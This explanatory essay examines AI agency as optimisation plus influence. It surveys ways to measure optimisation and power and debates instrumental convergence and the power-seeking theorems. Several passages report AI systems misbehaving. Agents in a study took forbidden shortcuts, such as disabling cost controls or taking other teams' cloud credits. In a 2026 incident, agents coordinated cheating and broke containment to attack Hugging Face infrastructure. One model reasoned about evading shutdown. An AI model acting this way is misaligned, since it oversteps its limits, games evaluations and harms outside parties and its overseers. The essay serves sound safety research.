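# Agency in AI as optimisation plus influence, and how goal-directedness is characterised

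## What does it mean to say that agency is optimisation plus influence?

In AI research, agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals. It comes in degrees. A thermostat has little or none, a person has a great deal, and the AI systems that companies sell as "agents" fall somewhere between. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophes care about agency because many of the scenarios they fear involve a capable system steadily pursuing a goal that nobody wanted.

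A 2022 account for developers of machine learning systems divides the danger from misaligned agents into three ingredients: misalignment, optimisation and influence over the world. Agency is, "loosely", the combination of optimisation and influence. If the account is right, a misaligned system that lacks either one cannot cause the catastrophe people fear. Engineers who do not know how to give a system the right goals might then still make it safe by removing its optimisation or its influence.

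### Policies, goals and language model agents

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. A programmer can write the rule by hand, or a training process can produce it. A utility function represents a goal by ranking outcomes numerically. For a program that plays the board game Go, it might assign 1 to a win and 0 to a loss. A good policy would then choose moves that make a win likely.

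Reinforcement learning trains a policy by scoring the system's actions with a reward and adjusting the policy so that high-scoring actions become more likely. When developers use it to teach mathematics or programming, the reward often comes from a fixed program that checks whether an answer matches the correct one or whether code runs as it should. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) gives a simplified objective for such training that amounts to J(θ) = E[f(y, r)], where θ is the model's adjustable parameters, y is an answer the model produces, r is the reference answer and f is the checker's score. Training adjusts θ to increase J, the average score. A high average does not show that the finished system has the reward as its goal, because a set of habits that happen to score well would produce the same average.

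A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word, then trained further to give useful answers. By itself, it only outputs text. A language model agent adds software that can act on that text. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is over. The agents in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, worked this way in an isolated computer terminal with files, logs, policy documents and command-line tools. Each action available to such an agent, such as sending an email or running code, is called an affordance.

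### Misalignment and instrumental convergence

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want. The 2022 account mostly treats it as a failure to generalise, in which a model learns an objective that fits its training data but goes wrong elsewhere. Its example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs in training but fails on unfamiliar cats, perhaps because it learned features that only happened to accompany cats in the training pictures. A more worrying variety is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other objective later. Alparslan and colleagues also distinguish two sources of the mismatch. The reward may fail to specify what developers want, or the model may develop internal objectives that diverge from the reward.

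A cat classifier that makes mistakes is a nuisance. Arguments that an AI system could cause a catastrophe usually rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for very different goals. An agent that makes paperclips and an agent that proves theorems both do better if nobody switches them off and if they have more resources. Most later writers discuss the idea in the form set out by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Influence is one of the means that are useful for nearly every goal, so a system that optimises hard may have reason to acquire influence that its developers never gave it. In that case, the two components of agency are not fully separate.

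The scope of the instrumental convergence thesis is disputed. In its fairly modest form, it claims that power would be useful for most goals. The argument for existential risk needs something close to a much stronger claim, that capable agents will pursue power and disempower humanity in the process. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the thesis, including a family of mathematical theorems about power-seeking, do not establish this strong version. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to reach a milder verdict. The thesis contains "at least an element of truth", but it may predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing a good deal about its final goals. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute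 power, which are the agents that worry people most.

In experiments, current systems show the behaviour in some conditions and hardly at all in others. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task the shortcut was to disable the cost controls that were about to end a training run; in another it was to take cloud credits from a different team without approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. When the experimenters blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut could finish the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. These are counts of actions, and the same action can come from a strategic choice or a learned association.

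In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated a far more serious incident with a similar trigger. During OpenAI evaluations, agents faced tasks that accidentally had no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 agents set up an unsanctioned message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of containment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, pointed out that much of this activity was not narrowly about cheating. For instance, the agents worked to get themselves better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. This is close to the behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom described.

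But more reinforcement learning does not always produce more of this behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 scenarios at 16 stages of training. Before reinforcement learning and an intermediate round of preference training, 25.0% of its answers contained reasoning about evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour or similar strategies. The share peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. Another AI model graded the answers, and at the peak a second grader agreed with only 55% of its verdicts, so the rise and fall are more reliable than the exact percentages. The researchers suggest that training against a narrow checker may focus a model on the reasoning that the checker rewards, without creating an open-ended pressure towards power. The model also gave only written answers and had no means of acting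 on them.

### The three ingredients and the four cases

In the 2022 account, optimisation means moving some part of the universe predictably towards a small set of target configurations. Influence is what other writers usually call power, a word the account avoids because readers could confuse it with "optimisation power". Robots and self-driving cars have direct influence. A language model that only writes text may have considerable indirect influence if powerful people act on what it writes.

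The account distinguishes four cases.

| Case | Misaligned? | Optimisation | Influence | Expected result | The account's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared agent | Yes | Strong | High | Possible catastrophe | A paperclip maximiser that converts the world, people included, into paperclips |
| Aligned | No | Strong | High | The system does what people want, effectively | None |
| Dormant | Yes | None: the system is not trying to do anything | High | Probably nothing | A deactivated nuclear bomb, as a comparison |
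| Sponge | Yes | Strong | None | Nothing in the real world | AlphaGo Zero and DALL-E 2, as of 2022 |

AlphaGo Zero is a Go-playing program from DeepMind, and DALL-E 2 is an image generator from OpenAI. The author counted both as sponges because neither built a model of the world or physically controlled anything in it, but added that this might change. The dormant case has no AI example.

Three ingredients, each present or absent, make eight combinations. Only four are named, and some of the author's other examples do not fit any of them. The author calls image classifiers sponges but also sees no optimisation in a classifier that makes a single pass over a picture, so such a program lacks both halves of agency. Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022, could play games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did not seem to the author to be an optimiser, but it did control the arm,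 which puts it nearer to the dormant case. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, predicted text very well but did not appear to steer the world towards any particular outcome, and it influenced only the person reading its output.

The author warned that developers might connect language models to systems with more direct influence. Developers have since done so on a large scale, and the terminal agents in *Instrumental Choices* are a modest example. The same model can therefore belong in different rows of the table when it answers questions in a chat window and when it has the credentials to a company's servers. The labels "dormant" and "sponge" describe a system in a particular setting, and they may stop applying if someone changes that setting.

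The account is also limited to misaligned systems. It leaves aside misuse by bad actors and disasters arising from conflict among many parties, so a terrorist who gets dangerous help from an obedient model is not a counterexample. The author assumes that the first dangerous general-purpose AI will come from scaling up present methods, and aims only at being "safe for now", without promising anything about the long run.

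### Where the components came from

The author presents none of these ideas as new. The definition of optimisation follows Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* almost word for word, but leaves out Flint's requirements that a system reach its targets from a wide range of starting points and still reach them when disturbed along the way. Flint also applies the term to whole physical systems, without assuming that a separate agent does the optimising. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree both qualify, although neither is a goal-directed agent. Agency therefore requires something more than optimisation in this sense, and the 2022 account adds influence.

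The risk vocabulary comes from safety engineering. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, the same author's notes on a course by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, breaks a risk into a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability to it. For influenza, these are the spread and severity of the virus, contact with carriers, and old age or poor health. The notes also describe the bow tie model, a diagram with a harmful event at its centre, preventive barriers on one side and measures to limit the damage on the other. In the 2022 account, misalignment is the hazard, and optimisation and influence are the threats that could turn it into a harmful event. Both texts acknowledge that such diagrams assume simple chains of cause and effect, whereas real accidents often arise from many interacting parts.

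### The claim in principle and the claim in practice

The account makes two claims about removing an ingredient, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

In principle, completely eliminating either optimisation or influence is sufficient for safety, even if nobody solves the alignment problem. If a catastrophe of this kind requires misalignment, optimisation and influence all at once, then removing any one of them prevents it. This doesn't mean that all three together would cause a catastrophe, since a weak misaligned agent might do little harm. The argument also doesn't extend to partial reductions, because a system with a tenth of the influence need not pose a tenth of the danger.

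The claim that removing either optimisation or influence would in principle prevent catastrophe may be true only by definition. If the catastrophe is by stipulation the work of a misaligned agent, and agency just is optimisation plus influence, then removing either one removes the agent. The claim is about more than definitions only if it means that a misaligned system will not do catastrophic damage when it has great influence but no optimisation, or when it is a powerful optimiser with no influence. Both halves are open to challenge. An influential system might cause a disaster through error without aiming at anything, and the original wording is only that such a system will "probably" not do much. Any output that a person reads and acts on is already some influence, so an optimiser with none may be one that nobody can use. It is also unclear whether optimisation and influence together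 amount to agency, since other writers list its parts differently.

The author thinks that complete elimination is probably impossible in practice, because weak AI systems are less useful than strong ones and developers will keep building strong ones. This is a forecast about people and markets, and whether it is right doesn't depend on whether the in-principle claim is true. The forecast could be wrong, for example, if someone found a design that gives up goals or affordances and still does most of the work that customers pay for. If the in-principle claim is false, the remedy would not work even if it were attainable.

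The author sees little hope of elimination and so proposes combining several imperfect barriers. Some weaken optimisation, for example by having a system stop at a good-enough result. Others limit influence by confining the system or penalising the changes it makes to its surroundings. An off switch serves as a backup to them all. The author compares the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, and does not expect any of them to work against a strong artificial general intelligence.

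## What is optimisation, and how is its strength measured?

To weaken or remove a system's optimisation, developers must be able to recognise and measure it. No formal definition is generally accepted. *Defining optimization*, by Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematics of agents, notes that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it" but have struggled to define it. Some proposals are based on the outcome a process reaches, and others on how the process responds to disturbance or what it computes internally.

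### Optimisation power in bits

The best-known measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were steering. The optimisation power of reaching an outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(y ≽ x),

where P(y ≽ x) is the baseline probability of an outcome y at least as good as x. If all outcomes are equally likely, this is just the fraction of them that are at least as good.

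A panel of ten on/off switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. Someone using it prefers to have as many switches on as possible. Only one setting in 1,024 is as good as having all ten on, so reaching it takes 10 bits of optimisation. With nine switches on, 11 settings are at least as good (the ten with nine on, plus the one with all ten on), so the score drops to about 6.5 bits. Each additional bit means that half as many settings are at least as good as the one reached.

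The score depends on the ordering. For someone who cares only about the first switch, the 512 settings with that switch on are equally best, so the same panel with all ten switches on scores only 1 bit. The score also depends on the baseline. If faulty springs push each switch on 90% of the time, all ten will be on by chance about 35% of the time, and the score falls to about 1.5 bits.

In practice, the baseline is hard to choose. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, uses a default distribution of what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. One reader objected that finding the right default is most of the problem. For example, getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this must already include a theory of which tasks are difficult.

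Choosing the ordering after seeing the outcome can also inflate the measure. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so anyone who decides afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that sequence can credit the mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore accepts calling something an optimiser only if stating what the supposed mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the overall description of what happens, and if no simpler mechanical description works as well.

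The score also doesn't measure effort. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. It can score only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then surrounds a star with machinery to keep checking that the coin is gone. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In one, all the digits must be the same, so there are only two solutions and the score is 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must encode a pleasant song. This has far more solutions, so the score is lower, although most people would find the task much harder. Yudkowsky replied that identical digits are harder to find for a searcher that tries outputs at random and learns only whether each one passes. People find them easily because they see a shortcut, which the measure doesn't take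 into account.

Other comments on the post bear on the account of agency as optimisation plus influence. An unintelligent person who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account can bring about outcomes that Einstein could not. A brilliant AI on a computer with sensors, but with no network, robot arm or human contact, will not steer anything. If the outcomes are states of the wider world, optimisation power already includes influence, and the isolated AI scores close to zero however well it reasons. AlphaGo Zero's score in bits holds only if the outcomes are results on a Go board, so any claim about how strongly a system optimises has to specify which outcomes it covers.

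Finally, the measure uses only the rank of an outcome. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with utility functions but doesn't succeed. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents, so it shouldn't change the score either. Measuring utility from the worst outcome meets this requirement, but then adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low. Another approach, based on work by John Wentworth, turns each extra unit of expected utility into one extra bit. This fails the requirement, because doubling the utility function doubles the score.

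### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* looks at what happens when someone interferes with a process. To apply the definition, one works through four steps:

1. Choose a whole physical system and list the configurations it could be in.
2. Identify a small target set of configurations.
3. Identify a larger set, the basin of attraction, from which the system tends to move into the target set.
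4. Disturb the system along the way. If it still heads for the same target set, it is an optimising system.

Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step downhill. The program minimises (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2), and each step subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x. If the first guess is 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and later guesses rise towards 1.41421. If someone changes the guess to 3 mid-run, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and later guesses fall back towards √2.

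The target set here is the state in which the computer's memory holds √2. The essay allows any number as the first guess, but with these settings the basin does not include every number. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, and a guess of 100 overshoots so far that the guesses after it grow without limit. Disturbances to other parts of the memory may crash the program.

A growing tree also passes the test. Flint imagines a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side, with one tree in it. The target set contains every arrangement of atoms in which the tree has reached its full size. The basin contains every arrangement with a viable tree or seed. A tree that loses a branch ends up with a different shape but still grows to full size, and many trees can regrow from a stump.

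For a thermostat, the system has to include the room and the heating and cooling equipment. The target set might be all configurations in which the room is between 19°C and 21°C. If someone opens a window, the temperature drops and the heater brings it back. The basin ends where the equipment can no longer return the room to that range, for example if the window stays open through an Arctic night.

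Billiard balls do not qualify as an optimising system, because moving one mid-game changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because a push moves it into a new orbit and it stays there.

On this approach, a system's strength is mainly its robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be. A ball rolling into a valley can still reach the bottom after a push, but a wall would stop it. If a robot can lift the ball over the wall, the combined system is a stronger optimiser. Robustness doesn't always match improbability, which is what bits measure. A lucky hole in one might score many bits, although a slight gust would have ruined it. A thermostat in mild weather is robust but scores few bits, because the room would probably have been comfortable anyway. Flint offers no single number for robustness, so this approach lacks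 the common scale that bits were supposed to provide.

The essay describes two further properties that help distinguish a robot from a tree. Duality is the extent to which the part that optimises is separable from the part it acts on. This division is clear in a robot moving a vase, but not in a tree. Retargetability is how easily a tiny physical change can give the system a different target. Flipping one sign in a robot's code might make it push a ball to the top of a hill instead of the bottom, just as competently, which is why misalignment is worrying in a capable machine.

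### Selection and control

Yudkowsky's measure compares an outcome with a space of possibilities. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that two rather different kinds of process fit this description, and that confusing them leads to mistakes.

In selection, a process generates many candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. A program that tries millions of settings for a neural network works this way, and so does natural selection. A bad candidate does little harm beyond the time it takes to test, because only the final choice matters.

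In control, a system gets one attempt and steers as it goes. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course in flight. Each correction affects what it can do next, and it can't fly many routes and then choose the best one.

Optimisation power is easier to measure for a selection process than for a controller. A selection process has an explicit list of candidates and a score, so one can fairly easily compare its final choice with a random candidate. A controller takes only one path, so one has to decide which other paths it could have taken and what an unsteered path would look like. One may also have to infer the controller's goal, since it need not represent one anywhere.

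Many systems combine the two. A chess program is a controller, because it plays each game once and every move counts, but it chooses moves by searching possible continuations. One can measure how well the search finds high-scoring moves within the program's model of the game, or how well the program does in actual games. A system with an inaccurate model could do very well on the first measurement and badly on the second.

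The distinction between selection and control helps make sense of sponge systems, which optimise strongly but have no influence. A sponge can be excellent at selection but can't control anything outside itself. Flint's examples mostly involve control, whereas AlphaGo Zero and DALL-E 2, the 2022 account's two examples of sponges, optimise within a game or an image.

Demski has no precise test for telling selection from control. One candidate is whether every step matters, as in control, or only the end result. Natural selection is a problem for this test because it seems to be selection, even though each generation has to survive. Demski ends by considering whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

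### Bottle caps and internal search

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) gives two counterexamples to a behavioural definition of optimisation, which says that a system optimises for something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap would count as an optimiser because it keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap or a loose one, although it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan's liver would count as an optimiser of his bank balance because without it he would be dead and earning nothing.

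Filan concedes that the cap does not refute Yudkowsky, who would not count it as an optimiser because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description. The liver is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it is complicated. Flint's definition excludes the cap because water that has already escaped shows no tendency to return. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimiser, because the person and the economy together form an optimising system, which need not contain any one part that does the optimising.

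The behavioural definition also wrongly excludes some optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go as well as he can while, unknown to him, the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning, even though he is plainly trying to win.

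Filan wanted a definition that people could apply to a program's source code before running it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed one based on internal structure in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Under this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, and an image classifier generally isn't either. The process that trains the classifier is an optimiser, because it searches through possible settings of the network.

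Training may sometimes produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call this a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose a system learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which during training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might skilfully find its way to the furniture.

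Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in response to this definition, pointing out that it excludes anything that steers without searching, including plants and probably guided missiles. A capable system of this kind could still be severely misaligned, although it would be less likely to plan a betrayal. The definitions classify some familiar cases as follows.

| Case | Optimising system (Flint)? | Selection or control (Demski)? | Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues)? |
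|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Neither | No |
| Growing tree | Yes | Control | No |
| Thermostat and room | Yes | Control | No |
| Program computing √2 | Yes | Selection | Yes |
| Chess program in a game | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Control, with selection inside | Yes |

### Formal work in 2026

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, treat the strength of optimisation as a dial. Their optimiser is a mathematical rule with three inputs: an amount of optimising power k, a value function g to aim for, and a starting probability distribution p over states of the world. It returns a new distribution and must satisfy four conditions:

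- When k is zero, the distribution stays the same.
- As k increases, the expected value of g never falls.
- As k increases without limit, the probability of a state whose value exceeds any given level below the maximum approaches 1.
- As k increases without limit, the expected value of g approaches the maximum.

The last two conditions are equivalent when values have upper and lower bounds. If values have no upper bound, an optimiser could raise the expected value by leaving nearly all the probability on worthless states and putting a tiny amount on ever more valuable ones. The condition on probability rules this out.

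One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which makes the probability of each state x proportional to p(x)e^(k·g(x)). The paper also describes an agent that controls a railway junction with four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The agent wrongly values the crash at 1.0 and the other settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. If all four start out equally likely, the formula makes the probability of a crash 25% when k is 0, 31% when k is 1, 70% when k is 10 and 99% when k is 50.

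This definition excludes bottle caps in a new way, by requiring retargetability. The rule has to work for any value function, whereas a cap holds the water in regardless of what anyone prefers. One can use k to compare weaker and stronger versions of one optimiser, but not to compare two different optimisers. This is because, in the Boltzmann case, doubling every value has the same effect as doubling k, and because the conditions permit an optimiser that jumps straight to the best state as soon as k is above zero.

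*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a similar adjustable parameter, λ, to represent "optimization pressure". Lowering λ tightens a soft constraint on the agent. Both papers use these parameters to study agents with slightly wrong objectives, and this work is relevant to proposals to limit optimisation, such as quantilisers.

Cross and colleagues belong to Dovetail, which is also developing a more general definition of optimisation. In Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization*, a system optimises when its state moves up some ordering over time. The ordering shows whether a system is optimising, but comparing how strongly two systems optimise requires an addition such as a probability measure or a utility function. Yudkowsky's baseline provides such a measure, so better notation is unlikely to remove the difficulty of choosing a baseline.

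Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, revises the idea of a mesa-optimiser by measuring how close a system's objective is to an ideal agent's, rather than checking whether the system performs a search. The ideal agent's objective combines curiosity with a drive to have many reliable options. Kapelko acknowledges that this ideal has "rather weak formal grounds", so the distance from it is hard to interpret.

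### Being optimised, optimising and having a goal

Several of these examples suggest that a system can be the product of optimisation without optimising anything itself. Hubinger and colleagues place most living things in this category. Evolution selected plants for reproductive success, but a plant only carries out the behaviours that evolution produced. Humans came from the same process and do search for ways to achieve their goals, though they seldom search for ways to spread their genes.

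Whether a system can optimise without having a goal depends on the definition. On Flint's definition it can, since a tree optimises without having one. Dovetail likewise regards agents as a special kind of optimisation process, one that is "trying" to make changes in a way that a ball rolling into a valley is not. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as having an objective. They distinguish this internal objective from a behavioural objective, which is the one the system's behaviour appears to serve. Even a brick has a behavioural objective if "behave exactly like this brick" counts as one, so a further test is needed to separate real goals from trivial ones.

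Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to produce coherent goals, but add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* concerns the closely related open question of whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one inside. If so, tests of behaviour could reveal a dangerous internal structure, but if not, a system might steer the world very effectively even though an inspector would find neither a search nor a goal inside it.

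## What is influence over the world, and how is it measured?

Influence is how much a system's outputs can change what happens in the world. Most work on measuring it uses small simulated worlds. Some researchers count the different futures an agent's actions could bring about, and others calculate how well the agent could do at a wide range of goals.

### Affordances, and direct and indirect influence

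The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers a particular animal. In AI, a system's affordances are the actions open to it. A list of affordances is by itself a poor guide to influence, because two systems with identical email accounts differ greatly in influence if one writes to interns and the other to government ministers.

Influence is direct when an output changes something without anyone deciding to act on it, as when a robot arm lifts a box or a command deletes a file. It is indirect when it passes through people's choices, as when a doctor follows a chatbot's suggestion. Indirect influence depends on how many people read the output, how much they trust it and what they have the power to do, so it can grow even if the system doesn't change. If a bank's staff stop checking a model's loan recommendations before following them, the model has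 almost as much influence over loans as if the bank had connected it to the payment system.

A system may also have much less influence now than it could gain. An agent that can read a file containing an account's password doesn't yet control the account, but it could use the password to log in.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. It treats the world as a communication channel: the agent sends a signal by acting and receives it through its sensors. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent could send this way. In symbols, it is

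max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Here A is the action, or sequence of actions, and S is what the agent senses afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference, called the mutual information, measures how much the action determines what the agent senses. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its available actions.

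Suppose an agent stands on a square grid and can move north, south, east or west. In the open, the four moves lead to four different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, and the agent stays where it is if it tries either one. That leaves three possible outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the agent in the corner chose its four moves equally often, it would stay put half the time and send only 1.5 bits. It reaches the maximum by choosing its moves so that the three outcomes are equally likely.

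When each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*. Over two moves, the agent in the open has 16 possible sequences, but they lead to only nine cells, so its empowerment is about 3.17 bits. From the corner it can reach six cells, which gives about 2.58 bits.

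Unreliable actions reduce an agent's empowerment. If the agent tries to turn a lamp on or off and gets the result it chose 89% of the time, its empowerment is about half a bit. If it gets that result only 50% of the time, its empowerment is zero, because the lamp's state no longer depends on what the agent does.

The measure ignores how the agent actually behaves. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" left behind. The measure also counts only effects that the agent can sense. This suits their purpose of finding a general drive that might guide animals and robots, but it is awkward for judging danger. A program that sends a harmful message and never learns the result would score nothing for it. One remedy is to choose different sensors. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex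 Behavior in Groups* (2026), the modeller specifies which parts of the future state count towards the score. Someone studying risk could select the parts that matter to people, whether or not the system observes them.

The modeller also has to decide what counts as an action. In an example from *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), an outside schedule drives a system. If the modeller mistakes the schedule for the system's own choice, the calculation gives 1 bit instead of the correct 0.

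Finally, measuring influence in bits leaves out how much the outcomes matter. A yes-or-no recommendation that a general always follows carries one bit, whether it concerns the lunch menu or a missile launch. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that in worlds with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to earn rewards that the agent learns about only later, provided that those rewards don't favour some states over others in advance. But the paper also shows that higher empowerment doesn't always mean a greater ability to earn rewards. An agent that can reliably reach either of two places may have more empowerment than one that can reach any of three less reliably, yet earn less on average. In continuous worlds, the gap between empowerment and the ability to earn rewards can be arbitrarily large, because an agent might control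 an enormous number of distinguishable outcomes that are almost equally good.

### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R gives every state a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect starting from state s, with rewards t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and values close to 1 represent a patient agent. The power of a state is then

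POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is an average over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end receives that state's reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. If it can settle in any of n states within one step, its power is n/(n + 1).

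| Places within one step where the agent can stay | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a dead end) | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

The two measures agree on the order here, but they differ when an agent has no influence or many options. An agent with no influence has zero empowerment, but its power is 0.50 because it gets an average reward by luck, so power is informative only when compared between states. As the number of options increases, empowerment keeps growing, but power levels off because the best of 1,024 random options is only slightly better than the best of 100.

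Turner and colleagues prefer power partly because empowerment requires a fixed number of steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. In another, two situations have the same empowerment, although only one lets the agent choose its midway stop and its final destination independently. They accept that a modified version could handle such cases. Ji and colleagues, for instance, average over future times with a discount rate, though someone still has to choose the rate.

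The definition of power assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so it can overstate an agent's power. For example, it would credit you with the power to win the lottery because some policy would have you buy the winning ticket. An appendix by Turner and colleagues offers a version based on the policies an agent knows how to find. In its example, an agent could end up in any of five final states, but two of them each require picking one exact action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 0.50. Its power rises to 0.75 once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and would be about 0.83 if it learned to reach all five.

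The agent's affordances stay the same throughout the example, and only its knowledge improves. Measured this way, influence depends partly on competence, so a developer who makes a system more capable without changing its tools also makes it more influential.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues also prove that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In a simple example of the argument, an agent chooses once between shutting down permanently and entering a room where it can stay forever in spot A or spot B. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward.

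Suppose the rewards for the three final states are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to assign these numbers to shutdown, A and B. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in two of them. In the other four, one of the spots in the room gets it, so entering the room is optimal.

The general proof pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with one that favours the room, which is made by swapping the rewards of shutdown and A. The reward functions that favour shutdown therefore can't be a majority.

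For this version of the theorem, the larger branch must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller branch's long-run options into some of the larger branch's. The long-run options in the two branches must also share no states with any other options the agent might want. The agent must maximise long-run average reward perfectly, in a finite world that it fully observes. Under these conditions, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. A related result covers any discount rate but needs a stricter match between the branches.

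Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that at least three quarters of rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown in the original paper's toy environment, up from a guaranteed half. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a junction that gives access to three final states and another that gives access to two of them. The first has more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but it is a detour on the way to the two shared states. With random rewards, the first junction is the better choice only a third of the time.

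An earlier theorem about resources, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, uses a model in which an agent gives a weight to each region of the universe. In one example, the agent gains a unit of energy by ruining a bit in one region and can spend it to improve a bit in another. If the region where people live has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 2, the agent does better by stripping that region to improve the other one, even though it gives the human region some weight.

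### Thorstad's criticism

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these results do little to show that AI systems will disempower humanity. He points out that the conclusion about regions depends on the weights, which designers could presumably set. If the weight on the human region is high enough, the same theorem implies that the agent will move resources towards people.

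Thorstad's main objection to Turner and colleagues is that keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. They use "power" to mean only being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent that wants to save whales can therefore have plenty of power without threatening anyone, and an agent that values only being shut down has the most power in the shutdown state. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

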